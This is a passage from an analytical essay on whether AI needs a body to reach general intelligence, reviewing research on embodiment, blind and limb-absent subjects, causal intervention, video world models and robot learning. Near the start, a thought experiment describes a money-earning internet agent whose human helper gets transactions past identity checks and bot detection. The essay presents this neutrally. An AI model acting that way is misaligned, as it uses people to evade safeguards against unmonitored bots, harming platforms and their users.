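The argument becomes much weaker when the fifth property is added. Ma and Narayanan say a system could in principle learn physical intuition from images and sound, and they cite models that have learned some physical concepts from visual input alone. But they concede that this is extremely inefficient compared with having a body, and that bodily experience may be the only practical way to gain that intuition. They also acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions.

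Their treatment of causality also has a gap. They write that interaction solves the problem of Searle's Chinese room, because an agent that acts and gets feedback can learn what causes what. This is in effect the robot reply, with software tools in place of arms and legs, and they don't discuss Searle's answer to it. They may not need to, because their definition requires the ability to learn what one's actions change, and a robot with Searle inside it could have that ability even if nothing in it understood Chinese.

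In one thought experiment about intelligence without a body, a language model roams the internet, keeps files as a memory and writes its own tools. It has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It might sell code fixes or small programs, compare what each line of work brings in, and expand the best one. A cooperative human transfers money and gets it past identity checks and bot detection, but contributes no ideas. The human mostly lends the agent a bank account and a legal identity, which a robot would lack too, so this help mostly doesn't amount to lending it a body.

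They also concede that AI will probably arise *first* from embodiment, because digital environments carry much less information than the physical world and a rich, consistent simulation is hard to build. But the internet agent in their example needs no simulated world, because the internet already exists. Either the example is a reason to doubt the concession, or the internet lacks something important that they do not identify.

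### What counts as a body?

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs et al., 2026), a report on an August 2025 workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, proposes the opposite hypothesis, that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. It suggests that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and that embodiment may be the key to the "actual" kind.

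Some of this disagreement is about what "embodied" means. Fellous and colleagues count simulated systems as embodied if they sense and act on their surroundings and keep an identity over time. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position: A Call for Embodied AI*, go further and count a router that learns from the traffic on a telecommunications network. Wallis (2026), in *LLMs and the ZPD*, also defends embodiment, but locates meaning less in the body than in the relationship between an agent and its environment. The internet agent that Ma and Narayanan offer as an example of intelligence without a body would count as embodied by some of these standards.

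| Source | What embodiment requires | Is the internet agent embodied? |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and Narayanan | Presence in physical space | No |
| Tan and Jaiswal | Sensing and moving in a physical or virtual environment, in a way that mirrors human experience | Probably not |
| Fellous and colleagues | Sensors, actuators and feedback from an environment, which may be simulated; usually a body with physical constraints | Unclear |
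| Wallis | Acting within an environment that gives the action its meaning | Probably |
| Paolo and colleagues | Perceiving, affecting and learning from an environment | Yes |

In a paper in the journal *Neuron*, Akila Kadambi of the University of Southern California (USC) and colleagues there, at the University of California, Los Angeles, and at Google DeepMind raise the same difficulty. According to a USC news release, *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026), they argue that AI lacks "internal" embodiment, the signals that a body uses to keep itself stable and that influence a person's decisions. People easily recognise a cluster of moving dots as somebody walking, for example, while AI systems have mistaken the dots for a constellation. Kadambi also argues that systems with something to lose would be safer, because having to survive gives a creature a built-in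 reason for caution.

But Kadambi and her colleagues want AI systems to simulate the role that internal states play in people, including the handling of uncertainty and limited resources, rather than copy human biology. A program in a data centre could in principle do that without skin or muscles. So the paper supports the view that current systems lack something people get from their bodies, but leaves open whether a machine would have to get it the same way. The mistake with the moving dots doesn't settle that either, since more training on video might also correct it.

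### Every agreed example has a body

Once these differences in wording are out of the way, the case for a physical body rests heavily on evolution. Fellous and colleagues note that the only agents that everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. They add that the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous with that of people. Paolo and colleagues likewise observe that all known forms of intelligence are embodied. As an argument:

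1. Every agreed example of intelligence has a body.
2. If intelligence were possible without a body, there would probably be an agreed example of it.
3. So intelligence requires a body.

Premise 1 is true, but partly because of the word "agreed". Chen and colleagues think language models already have general intelligence. If they are right, language models are a counterexample, and the premise excludes them only because other researchers disagree.

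The argument's main weakness is premise 2. Natural selection works on things that survive and reproduce, and on Earth all of those have had bodies, so evolution would have produced only embodied intelligence whether or not intelligence requires a body. The fact that all agreed examples of intelligence have bodies therefore gives no reason to prefer either hypothesis. Those examples are also all made of cells and need food, but few researchers conclude that AGI will need food. Similarly, every animal that can fly under its own power flaps its wings, but aeroplanes fly without flapping theirs.

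Over billions of years, evolution led from simple organisms with bodies to people who can do mathematics. This shows that the whole route, including long childhoods, language and culture, is sufficient. A body alone clearly isn't, since worms have bodies too. Showing that a body is *necessary* would require ruling out every other route, and successes on this route cannot do that. The evidence is still useful to an engineer, who may sensibly prefer a method that has worked once to one that might never work.

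*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) lists invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness, along with language, as requirements for the greatest human achievements. It attributes the present limits of chatbots to their lack of a body and apparent lack of awareness. But every composer and physicist has had a body, so we cannot tell from human achievement alone which items on the list are essential.

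In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) notes that people are the only undisputed case of general intelligence, which leaves us with a sample of one. He proposes counting something as a requirement only if any general intelligence would need it, not merely because people have it. To show that a body passes this test, someone would have to identify an ability that general intelligence needs and that a system could get only through a body. The obvious candidate is a practical grasp of how physical things behave, and whether a system needs a body to acquire it is a question for experiments.

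## How much can be learned about the physical world without a body?

No experiment can raise a person or an animal without a body, so researchers instead study subjects who lack one part of the usual contact with the world, such as walking, arms or sight, and test what they still learn. For example, if people born blind know the shapes of animals they have never touched, sight is not necessary for that knowledge, though hearing and touch still might be. Language models lack all of these kinds of contact, so they are a more direct test, but they learn from text and pictures that people with bodies produced.

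### Kittens on a carousel

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs on a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked and pulled the other around in a carrier, so both saw much the same thing. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and an apparent drop on the other. According to *Rediscovering Richard Held*, the kittens that had walked told the two sides apart, but the passengers showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that an animal's own movements are crucial for developing visual skills.

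A passenger kitten that wanders out over the drop may be unable to see it, or may see it but not know how to move its legs in response. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* sets out the second possibility, that both kittens had the same visual experiences but only the walker had learned to connect them with commands to its muscles.

If the passengers couldn't see depth, a system that only watches may never learn some basic facts about space, however much it watches. If they could see depth but not use it, a system can learn a great deal by watching, and needs some experience of action mainly to use what it has learned. Held and Hein reported that the passengers behaved normally after about two days of running around in the light. That fits the second possibility a little better, although the passengers could also have learned to see depth during those two days.

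### Recognising actions without the limbs to perform them

Watching someone wave activates parts of the brain that control waving. According to motor simulation theories, people understand what others are doing through this internal imitation. If understanding depended entirely on it, people born without arms should struggle to recognise what others do with theirs.

*Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) compared eight people born without complete upper limbs, one of whom also had no legs, with 27 people of similar age. In the first experiment, an actress mimed 20 actions, such as playing a guitar. Participants saw the first third of a second of each mime, then slightly longer clips in 14 steps, until they could name the action. The eight people born without complete upper limbs did at least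 as well as the comparison group, typically needing 4.3 steps compared with 4.7.

The second experiment showed an actor as 12 moving dots, one for each main joint, much like the display that AI systems have mistaken for a constellation. This time the missing arms did make a difference. The seven participants who had legs typically recognised 10 of the 20 arm actions, compared with 14 for the comparison group, and 18 of the 20 other actions, compared with 17. The participant with neither arms nor legs did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. When an actor mimed the same 20 arm actions in ordinary video, both groups recognised nearly all of them, so the participants had trouble with the dot display rather than with the actions themselves.

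Vannuscorps and Caramazza had earlier tested five of these people and concluded that vision alone could be enough even for the dots, because two of them did well. After testing more people, they changed their minds. They now think that people recognise familiar actions by matching what they see against memory, and that silent imitation helps when the view is poor. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* likewise found that people born with facial paralysis can recognise expressions efficiently, but it does not show how most people do it.

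Eight people is a small group, and only three had no upper limbs at all. One had working hands attached just below the shoulders. All eight had spent decades moving, eating and dealing with objects in other ways. So the study shows that a person can learn to recognise an action by watching others, without being able to do it the same way. A limit to this knowledge appeared only in unusual conditions, which is a reason not to judge a machine's understanding of movement by its performance on clear, ordinary videos alone.

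### What blind people know about appearance

John Locke thought that someone born blind might learn facts about colour but would never understand it. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 adults who had been blind from birth, and two sighted groups of 20 and 35, to order animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people largely agreed about everything except colour. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* gives an example of a difference in their answers about size. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only the sighted participants thought that bears were larger than cows.

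The disagreement about colour is surprising, because colour is the feature of an animal's appearance that sighted people find easiest to describe. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and her colleagues think that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. A bat is a mammal, so it probably has fur, and it flies, so it is probably shaped like a bird. This method works well for texture and shape, but it doesn't help much in working out whether a hippo is grey or brown.

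Another possibility is that ordinary speech contains less information about colour than one would expect. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, argue that sighted people's speech does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. People seldom tell each other that an elephant is grey. If this is right, the blind participants' errors come from gaps in what people say, and a language model that learns from the same kind of speech would have the same gaps in its knowledge.

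Locke was probably wrong about understanding. Rosen's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, written for Johns Hopkins University, describes a later study by Marina Bedny's group. Blind people in the study were less likely than sighted people to say that a banana is yellow, but they reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two cars, because the colour of a stop sign has a function and the colour of a car usually doesn't. Both groups also drew similar conclusions about invented objects, which no one could have described to them before.

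These studies show that a person can learn a lot about what things look like, and why, without ever seeing them, but they don't show that language alone was enough. A blind child handles toys, climbs stairs and knows how big a dog is compared with her own body. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, a 2025 experiment, found that blind participants produced gestures less often than sighted participants for animals and for objects too large to handle, but that the two groups did not differ for objects people pick up and use. Blind people's knowledge was most like sighted people's where they had their own experience to draw on.

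### What language models learn from text

A language model trained only on text has never had a body or senses, so it can help separate what people learn from language from what they learn in other ways. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales, with the same instructions given to human volunteers. Seven scales, such as how exciting or pleasant a word is, had no direct connection with the senses. Six concerned the senses, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it. Five concerned movement, such as how much one experiences something through leg movements. The human ratings came from two surveys, with 829 and 3,500 participants.

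People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table shows in how many comparisons they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Type of scale | Comparisons (scales × four models) | Model agreed about as well as a person would | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not directly about the senses or movement | 28 | 16 | 7 of 7 |
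| Senses | 24 | 4 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 | 2 of 5 |

GPT-4 achieved all six successes on the senses and movement. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives correlations between the human rankings and those of two of the models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. For how good or bad a word is, both correlations were above 0.9. For leg movements, they were 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4.

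GPT-3.5 learned only from text, while GPT-4 also learned from images. On the vision scale, the correlation rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4. In the published study, the more closely a scale was related to vision, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. This relationship accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with 26% for a similar pair of Google models. Xu and colleagues think this indicates that images helped, and suggest that the benefit spread to related senses such as touch. But the models in each pair also differed in other ways that their developers hadn't disclosed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images.

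*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a model can improve on these scales without gaining any senses. The researchers started with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that accepts images. Its ratings for vision correlated at −0.08 with people's, which suggests that exposure to images does not guarantee humanlike ratings. They trained it further on human ratings of 2,358 concepts and tested it on 1,572. They measured how closely the model and people agreed on which words have similar sensory and bodily associations, as "pasta" and "noodles" would for most people. Agreement rose from 0.19 to 0.72. For "shouter", the original model gave fairly similar ratings across the senses and parts of the body, while the retrained one gave high ratings for hearing and the mouth, as people do.

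Some of what the model learned applied beyond its training data. Training on Dutch ratings raised agreement on English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but agreement about movement also improved, from 0.11 to 0.35. However, when Wu and colleagues presented the training material as questions and answers, the model's ratings barely improved. A person who had learned how shouting feels could use that knowledge in either format. The model may have learned mainly how people fill in rating scales.

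Knowing how people experience an object is also different from knowing how the object behaves. Someone could give very odd answers about how much a wheelbarrow involves the torso and still know exactly when it will tip over. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) finds that models also anchor the meaning of abstract concepts differently from people, so the mismatch extends beyond words for physical things. Ratings like these are evidence that models do not have human concepts, but weaker evidence about whether models understand the physical world.

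Earlier researchers had looked inside models for information about how things are arranged. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any description of the board. They could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal states. When they altered those states to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in the new position. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later found that a linear formula could extract approximate latitudes and longitudes from the Llama 2 models' internal states for place names.

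So a system can recover spatial structure from sequences of symbols. The Othello experiment also showed that the system used that structure, while the map of place names does not show whether it did. But Othello has exact rules and only 64 squares, and people write much more about which cities are near each other than about how a full mug slides across a wet table.

### Seeing and doing

No amount of observation can answer some questions about the world. Suppose a factory records how workers cooled each of 1,000 metal parts and whether the part later cracked. Half of the slowly cooled parts cracked, compared with a fifth of those cooled quickly. These records alone cannot show whether slow cooling causes cracks.

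Now suppose that half of the metal was brittle, that the workers could often tell by its sound, and that they cooled brittle parts slowly in the hope of saving them. The factory's log doesn't mention brittleness. The full picture might look like this:

| | Slow cooling | Fast cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Brittle metal | 240 of 400 cracked (60%) | 60 of 100 cracked (60%) |
| Good metal | 10 of 100 cracked (10%) | 40 of 400 cracked (10%) |
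| What the log shows | 250 of 500 cracked (50%) | 100 of 500 cracked (20%) |

In this factory, the speed of cooling has no effect on cracking. Brittleness is a hidden common cause that makes both slow cooling and cracks more likely.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the distinction. Let X be slow cooling and Y a crack. P(Y|X) is the probability of a crack among the parts that workers happened to cool slowly, which is 50%. P(Y|do(X)) is the probability of a crack if somebody makes every part cool slowly, whatever its metal. Half of the parts are brittle, so the second probability is:

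P(Y|do(X)) = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

It is also 35% if somebody makes every part cool fast.

In a second factory, all of the metal is the same, workers choose the speed of cooling at random, and slow cooling raises the chance of a crack from 20% to 50%, so P(Y|do(X)) is 50%. But the second factory's log could be identical to the first one's. With other numbers for the hidden metal, a third factory would produce the same log even though slow cooling *prevents* some cracks there. A system with only the log cannot determine which factory it came from, even if the log is a million lines longer.

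Background knowledge can sometimes replace an experiment. If the log recorded which parts were brittle, and the reader knew that nothing else affected both cooling and cracks, the reader could do the calculation above. Otherwise, somebody has to intervene. A worker could toss a coin for each part and cool it slowly if the coin came up heads. Brittle parts would then be equally common in both groups. In the first factory, about 35% of each group would crack. In the second, about 50% of one group and 20% of the other would crack.

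To learn what cooling does, a system needs an intervention and an accurate record of it, and a body is only one way to get them. A system that reads the results, and reads that a coin toss decided the cooling, has the same evidence about cooling as the worker who stood at the furnace, no matter who tossed the coin. A robot that only watched the furnace all year would have no better evidence than a reader of the original log.

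Books and websites contain many such records, from clinical trials to forum posts by people who replaced one part at a time until their car started. This is a problem for Ma and Narayanan's claim that a program that never interacts with its surroundings could imitate patterns but not generalise beyond its training.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a program to imitate an expert that first experimented on a small system of linked variables and then used what it had discovered to reach a goal. The program took no actions of its own during training, and certain causal links never appeared in the examples. When the researchers then let it act, it experimented on unfamiliar systems, discovered links of the kind missing from its training, and used them. A language model could also do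 this after seeing a few written examples of experiments with explanations.

The program had learned how to investigate a system from records of someone else's experiments. It still had to intervene on the new system, which no record covered, but it did so by setting variables in software. Ma and Narayanan are therefore right that a new causal question can require interaction, but a system can learn how to answer one without having interacted before. However, the experiments were small and tidy, and the expert in the training data always experimented sensibly, whereas real records include many experiments in which people changed several things at once.

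### LeCun's case for learning from the senses

Yann LeCun argues that text contains too little information about the world, and that a system has to learn a world model from continuous sensory data such as video. In a calculation that he published on social media in 2024, he compared a large language model with a child of four:

- The model learns from about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, which come to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading for eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through them.
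- The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Its two optic nerves have about two million fibres in all, and each carries roughly 10 bytes a second, so it has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes.

On these figures, the child has seen about 50 times as much data as the model was trained on. LeCun also points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and he attributes this to a world model the teenager already has.

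A byte of video is usually much less informative than a byte of text, because one frame is almost the same as the next. LeCun accepts that video is repetitive but considers this an advantage, because a system can learn only from what it can partly predict, and repetition makes prediction possible. That is a fair point about training, but the repetition also makes the number of bytes a poor measure of how much there is to learn.

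A harder problem for the argument is that people blind from birth receive none of the bytes in LeCun's estimate for the child, yet still learn what shape animals are and why stop signs are all one colour. LeCun could reply that they get much of the same knowledge from touch, hearing and movement. If so, his wider point about the senses still holds, but his calculation doesn't support it very well because it counts only vision.

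His argument about what people leave out of text is stronger. A short video shows how a towel folds over the edge of a chair, and the learner doesn't need a body to watch it.

### Learning from video and a little robot data

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, is the most direct test of his proposal. It describes a model trained at Meta in two stages. The first used more than a million hours of internet video, which showed what happened but contained no information about anyone's intentions or muscle commands. The second added less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm.

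During the first stage, the training software hid patches of each video and the model had to fill in what was missing. It did not have to draw the missing pixels. One network, the encoder, turns video into lists of numbers that describe it, and another, the predictor, uses the visible parts to guess the numbers for the hidden parts. Training adjusts both networks to make this quantity as small as possible:

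‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here y is the complete video, x is the video with patches hidden, E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Δ marks where the hidden patches were. The bars stand for the total size of the differences between the two lists. Ē is a slowly changing copy of the encoder, an average of its recent versions. Without a precaution like this, the encoder could get a perfect score by producing the same numbers for every video.

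A model that predicts a description can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the position of each blade of grass in a field, and focus on things like the path of a ball. The survey *World Models* (2026) treats this as a shift away from generative models, which try to reconstruct every detail.

After the first stage, the model was like the kitten in the carrier. It had been exposed to a great deal of movement but could not predict what its own commands would do. In the second stage, Assran and colleagues left the encoder unchanged and trained a new predictor on the arm recordings, from a public collection called Droid. People had operated the arm by remote control. Each recording gave the gripper's position, angle and opening in every frame, but not what the operator was trying to do or whether it worked. From about 23,000 of these recordings, the predictor learned to predict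 what the scene would look like after a given movement.

The system receives a picture of the goal, predicts the result of many possible movements, and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. The arm makes that movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the system plans again. Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that other researchers had trained on more than a million recorded robot movements, after training Octo further on all of Droid.

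| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with robot data |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a place | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

With only 20 attempts at each task, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. The system even did better at picking up a box and moving it than at simply grasping one, although the first task includes the second. It also had help from Assran and colleagues. For the tasks that involved putting an object elsewhere, they gave it pictures of two intermediate steps as well as the goal. They also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked well, since the model had to infer from the picture which way the arm would move. Planning each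 movement took 16 seconds, and the model's predictions became less accurate the further ahead they extended.

Even so, this is good evidence that a system can learn most of what it needs for simple handling by watching, and the rest from a few interventions made by people. The model needed an arm to perform the tasks, but it had not controlled one while learning. This also supports the more hopeful interpretation of the kitten experiment, at least for machines, that the passenger kitten may have learned a lot from the ride and lacked only the connection to its legs. The result does not show that text would have been enough, and knowing how to move cups around a table is a small part of what people know about objects.

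Results are more mixed on tests of physical reasoning from video. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues tested an earlier version of the model on pairs of videos, one of which showed something impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. They counted the model as correct if its predictions were less accurate for the impossible video. It was right 98% of the time on a set called IntPhys, without training on the task. But later that year Florian Bordes and colleagues made a harder version with more complicated scenes. Most of the models they tested did about as well as guessing, while people were almost always right.

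Benno Krojer and colleagues tried another way to rule out lucky shortcuts. They made pairs of nearly identical videos in which the same question has opposite answers, and gave credit only if a system got both right. People scored 92.9%, and guessing would score 25%. After Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model, it scored 44.5%, among the best results for models of its size. These were fairly small models from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what the largest systems could do in 2026. They do show that a system can predict video well enough to move a cup and still miss things that almost any person would notice.

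Video also leaves out what a camera cannot record, such as how heavy a box is before somebody lifts it or how hard a person is squeezing an egg. A system could get this information from force-measuring gloves or robot hands used by a person or another machine. But far fewer recordings of force exist than videos, and somebody has to make them.

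## Could a system without a body speed up robotics?

A system that had learned a great deal about the physical world from text and video would still need machines or people to do its physical work. Amodei suggests that it could get better machines by speeding up robotics research. This is a demanding test of the effects claim, because engineers have found physical skills harder to automate than most intellectual ones.

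### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec noted that computers could already play draughts as well as a capable adult but could not see and move about as well as a one-year-old. Like Brooks, he pointed to evolution, which has refined perception and movement for so long that people do both without noticing how much computation they take. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and feels hard, but it may take much less computation.

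A second explanation is a lack of data. People have written down a great deal of their reasoning but very little about movement, such as how tightly they hold a sponge. A system without a body could supply much of what is missing if movement mainly requires more computing power and better algorithms. But if it mainly requires records of physical experience, people or machines would have to make those records.

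By 2026 the paradox applied much less to recognising objects than to handling them. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let four general-purpose AI models control simulated robots. Each model received camera images, chose where the gripper should go next, and received new images after the movement, while ordinary software calculated the joint commands. The researchers compared the results with those of specialised robot models on the leaderboard of the same benchmark, RoboColiseum. The table shows the two highest-ranked systems of each kind.

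| System | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | General manipulation | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon (robot model) | 89.6% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 86.5% |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied (robot model) | 89.1% | 74.4% | 64.4% | 79.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (general-purpose, Anthropic) | 96.6% | 82.5% | 46.7% | 79.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (general-purpose, OpenAI) | 99.4% | 78.3% | 45.9% | 80.4% |

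Astra almost always picked the right object, but it did much worse at tasks like pouring and scooping. All four general-purpose models scored zero at stacking bowls, mainly because they kept failing to grasp the rim until they ran out of moves. Even the specialised models earned about two-thirds of the marks for manipulation, and because the benchmark gives partial credit, they fully completed a smaller share of the tasks.

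### What robots can do in late 2026

A robot foundation model is a large neural network, trained on data from many robots and tasks, that turns images and instructions into movements. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported that its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes not in its training data. Later that year it reported that a successor could fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. It also reported that practice on real robots had roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks.

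Developers choose the tasks in such papers, and often the objects and starting positions. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) points out that most robotics benchmarks measure performance on particular tasks and provide little evidence about generalisation. For example, a robot that succeeds 95% of the time at folding one company's towels on that company's table could have almost any success rate elsewhere.

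*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly performance falls as conditions become less familiar. It tested Claude Opus 5 on several collections of simulated robot tasks in two ways. In one, Claude wrote an ordinary program to control the robot. In the other, Claude collected successful runs of such programs and used them to train π0.5 further.

| What was new in the test | Program written by Opus 5 | π0.5, trained further by Opus 5 |
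|---|---|---|
| Starting positions only | 87.8% | 73.2% |
| The scene, or a fault in the robot | 59.7% | 55.3% |
| The task | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| The task, the simulator and the robot's command system | 28.7% | 10.2% |

Before the tests with new tasks, Opus 5 could practise in the new scenes without knowing what the task would be, so even the lowest figures come from systems with some preparation. The two methods also failed differently. When Wang and colleagues moved the camera, the success rate of the programs fell to 9% because they still calculated positions from the camera's old location. The retrained robot model still succeeded 69% of the time.

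Changing the robot can also create work, as Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, because a model that generalises well may still need adjusting before it runs on a particular body. Robots in late 2026 can therefore be quite dependable at tasks they have practised, under similar conditions, but not at new tasks in new places.

### The shortage of robot data

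Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in a 2025 article in *Science Robotics* that a person would need about 100,000 years to get through the text and images used to train large models. Robot datasets are far smaller. Physical Intelligence trained its first general model on about 10,000 hours of robot data, or a little over a year. In November 2025 another company, Generalist AI, said it had 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate it would need roughly 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's figure.

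The comparison shows how scarce robot data is, but not how much of it a robot needs. A robot model usually starts from a network that has already learned from text and images, so it doesn't have to learn what a cup is from robot data. V-JEPA 2, for example, learned mostly from video and then needed only a little robot data to move cups.

Some researchers expect simulation and human video to fill the rest of the gap. In 2025 the chip company NVIDIA said it had generated the equivalent of 6,500 hours of robot demonstrations in 11 hours of computing. Goldberg accepts that simulation works well for walking and acrobatics but is much more doubtful about handling objects, where small errors in simulated contact matter a lot. Video shows real contact but doesn't record the forces involved.

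Language models can write programs that produce simulated data. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) describes a method in which a general-purpose model writes a control program that can use the simulator's internal information. The program's successful runs become training examples for π0.5, which receives only camera images and the robot's joint readings, as it would on a real robot.

The method works best for tasks that a program can already do. Across 305 simulated tasks, Wang and colleagues found that the retrained π0.5 did better than the program it learned from on 15, worse on 126, and equally well on the rest. The program never succeeded on 11 of the tasks in the final test, and π0.5 succeeded at least once on only two of those. So computation can turn one working solution into thousands of examples, but when no program can do a task, a person may still have to demonstrate it or a robot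 may have to practise it.

### From simulation to a real robot

The sim-to-real gap is the drop in performance when a robot controller trained in simulation runs on a physical robot. A simulator contains assumptions about how heavy, slippery and springy everything is, and the controller can come to depend on ones that are wrong.

A common remedy, domain randomisation, varies those assumptions during training. Let θ stand for the controller's settings and ξ for physical quantities such as friction, weight and motor delay. Training looks for the θ that makes this average as large as possible:

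J(θ) = E_ξ∼p [R(θ, ξ)]

R is how well the controller does in a simulated world with the properties ξ, and p describes how often each combination of properties comes up. If the real robot resembles some of the simulated ones, the controller has in effect already been trained on it. But if every simulated banana is rigid, more training in simulation won't prepare the controller for bananas that squash. Making p wider can also hurt performance, because a controller that has to work on both ice and rubber may be worse on each than one trained only for that surface.

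Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared simulation with reality in *ENPIRE*. They had coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own, develop a way for a robot to push a T-shaped block onto a target. All three agents succeeded in simulation, and two reached a 95% success rate within about two hours. Two of the three failed on real robot arms, where friction, the movement of the block and the behaviour of the arms varied between trials and between machines.

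A system without a body can write a better simulator, choose what to randomise, and adjust the simulation to fit measurements, but a person or machine still has to take those measurements and try the result on a robot. Practising on a real robot is also sometimes easier than building an accurate simulation. When Wang and colleagues moved their system to a robot hand with 22 joints, the agent learned entirely on the real hand, and an accurate simulation of the hand later proved hard to build.

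### Touch

In a September 2025 essay, "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity", Rodney Brooks argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models succeeded because researchers had good ways of capturing the data that mattered. No comparable tradition exists for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, but companies that build humanoids train them largely on videos of people at work. Brooks describes an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips takes several times as long to light a match, even though they can see it.

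The failures that Wang and colleagues recorded fit his view that contact is the hard part. In 21,552 attempts at simulated tasks, an object's distance, angle and surroundings hardly predicted whether the robot would succeed. Among attempts with a recorded gripper width, the gripper had closed on nothing in 78% of the failures and 18% of the successes. But a robot can detect an empty gripper from the position of its fingers, without thousands of receptors.

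Crude signals can also replace some of what a fingertip feels. The agents in Xiao and colleagues' experiment used the turning force of the gripper's motor to detect when an object was slipping, which the researchers found crucial for precise work. With such signals, the robots put pins into 4-millimetre holes. The 22-joint hand learned to type random digits on a number pad within two and a half hours. It then typed the first 100 digits of π three times at about five keys a second, with one mistake in total.

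Some failures that look like clumsiness may come from gaps in knowledge. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the manipulation failures in the RoboColiseum tests to a poor understanding of how to hold and use objects. Explicit advice on handling a pot improved the robot's grasp. Reasoning could plausibly correct such mistakes.

These results limit how far Brooks's argument extends, but they don't refute it. A number pad stays still and gives way in a predictable direction. Finding a key in a full pocket, where sight is almost useless, would be a better test. For tasks like that, engineers will probably need better touch sensors and many hours of recordings from them, and a system can't produce either by reasoning alone.

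### Hardware cost, wear and manufacture

Robot bodies have become much cheaper. In 2025 the Chinese manufacturer Unitree announced a small humanoid for about $5,900, though a low price is little evidence of what its hands can do or how long they will last. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the robots wore through their gripper pads during physical practice.

Software can compensate for some wear. Wang and colleagues also gave agents simulated robots with hidden faults, such as worn pads or a badly calibrated arm. When Opus 5 could reuse programs saved from earlier tasks, it reached a 96% success rate within half an hour. This could let cheap or ageing robots do work that would otherwise require better ones. But software can't replace a worn pad or compensate for a broken motor in a robot's only arm.

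Manufacturing takes even more physical work. A system could propose a lighter gearbox in minutes, simulate the stresses and write to suppliers, but somebody would then have to make the gearbox, run it until it broke, and set up a production line. How fast the number of robots could grow depends on much more than the design. None of the experiments with language models and robots described here tested whether a model could design better hardware.

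### Reliability and safety

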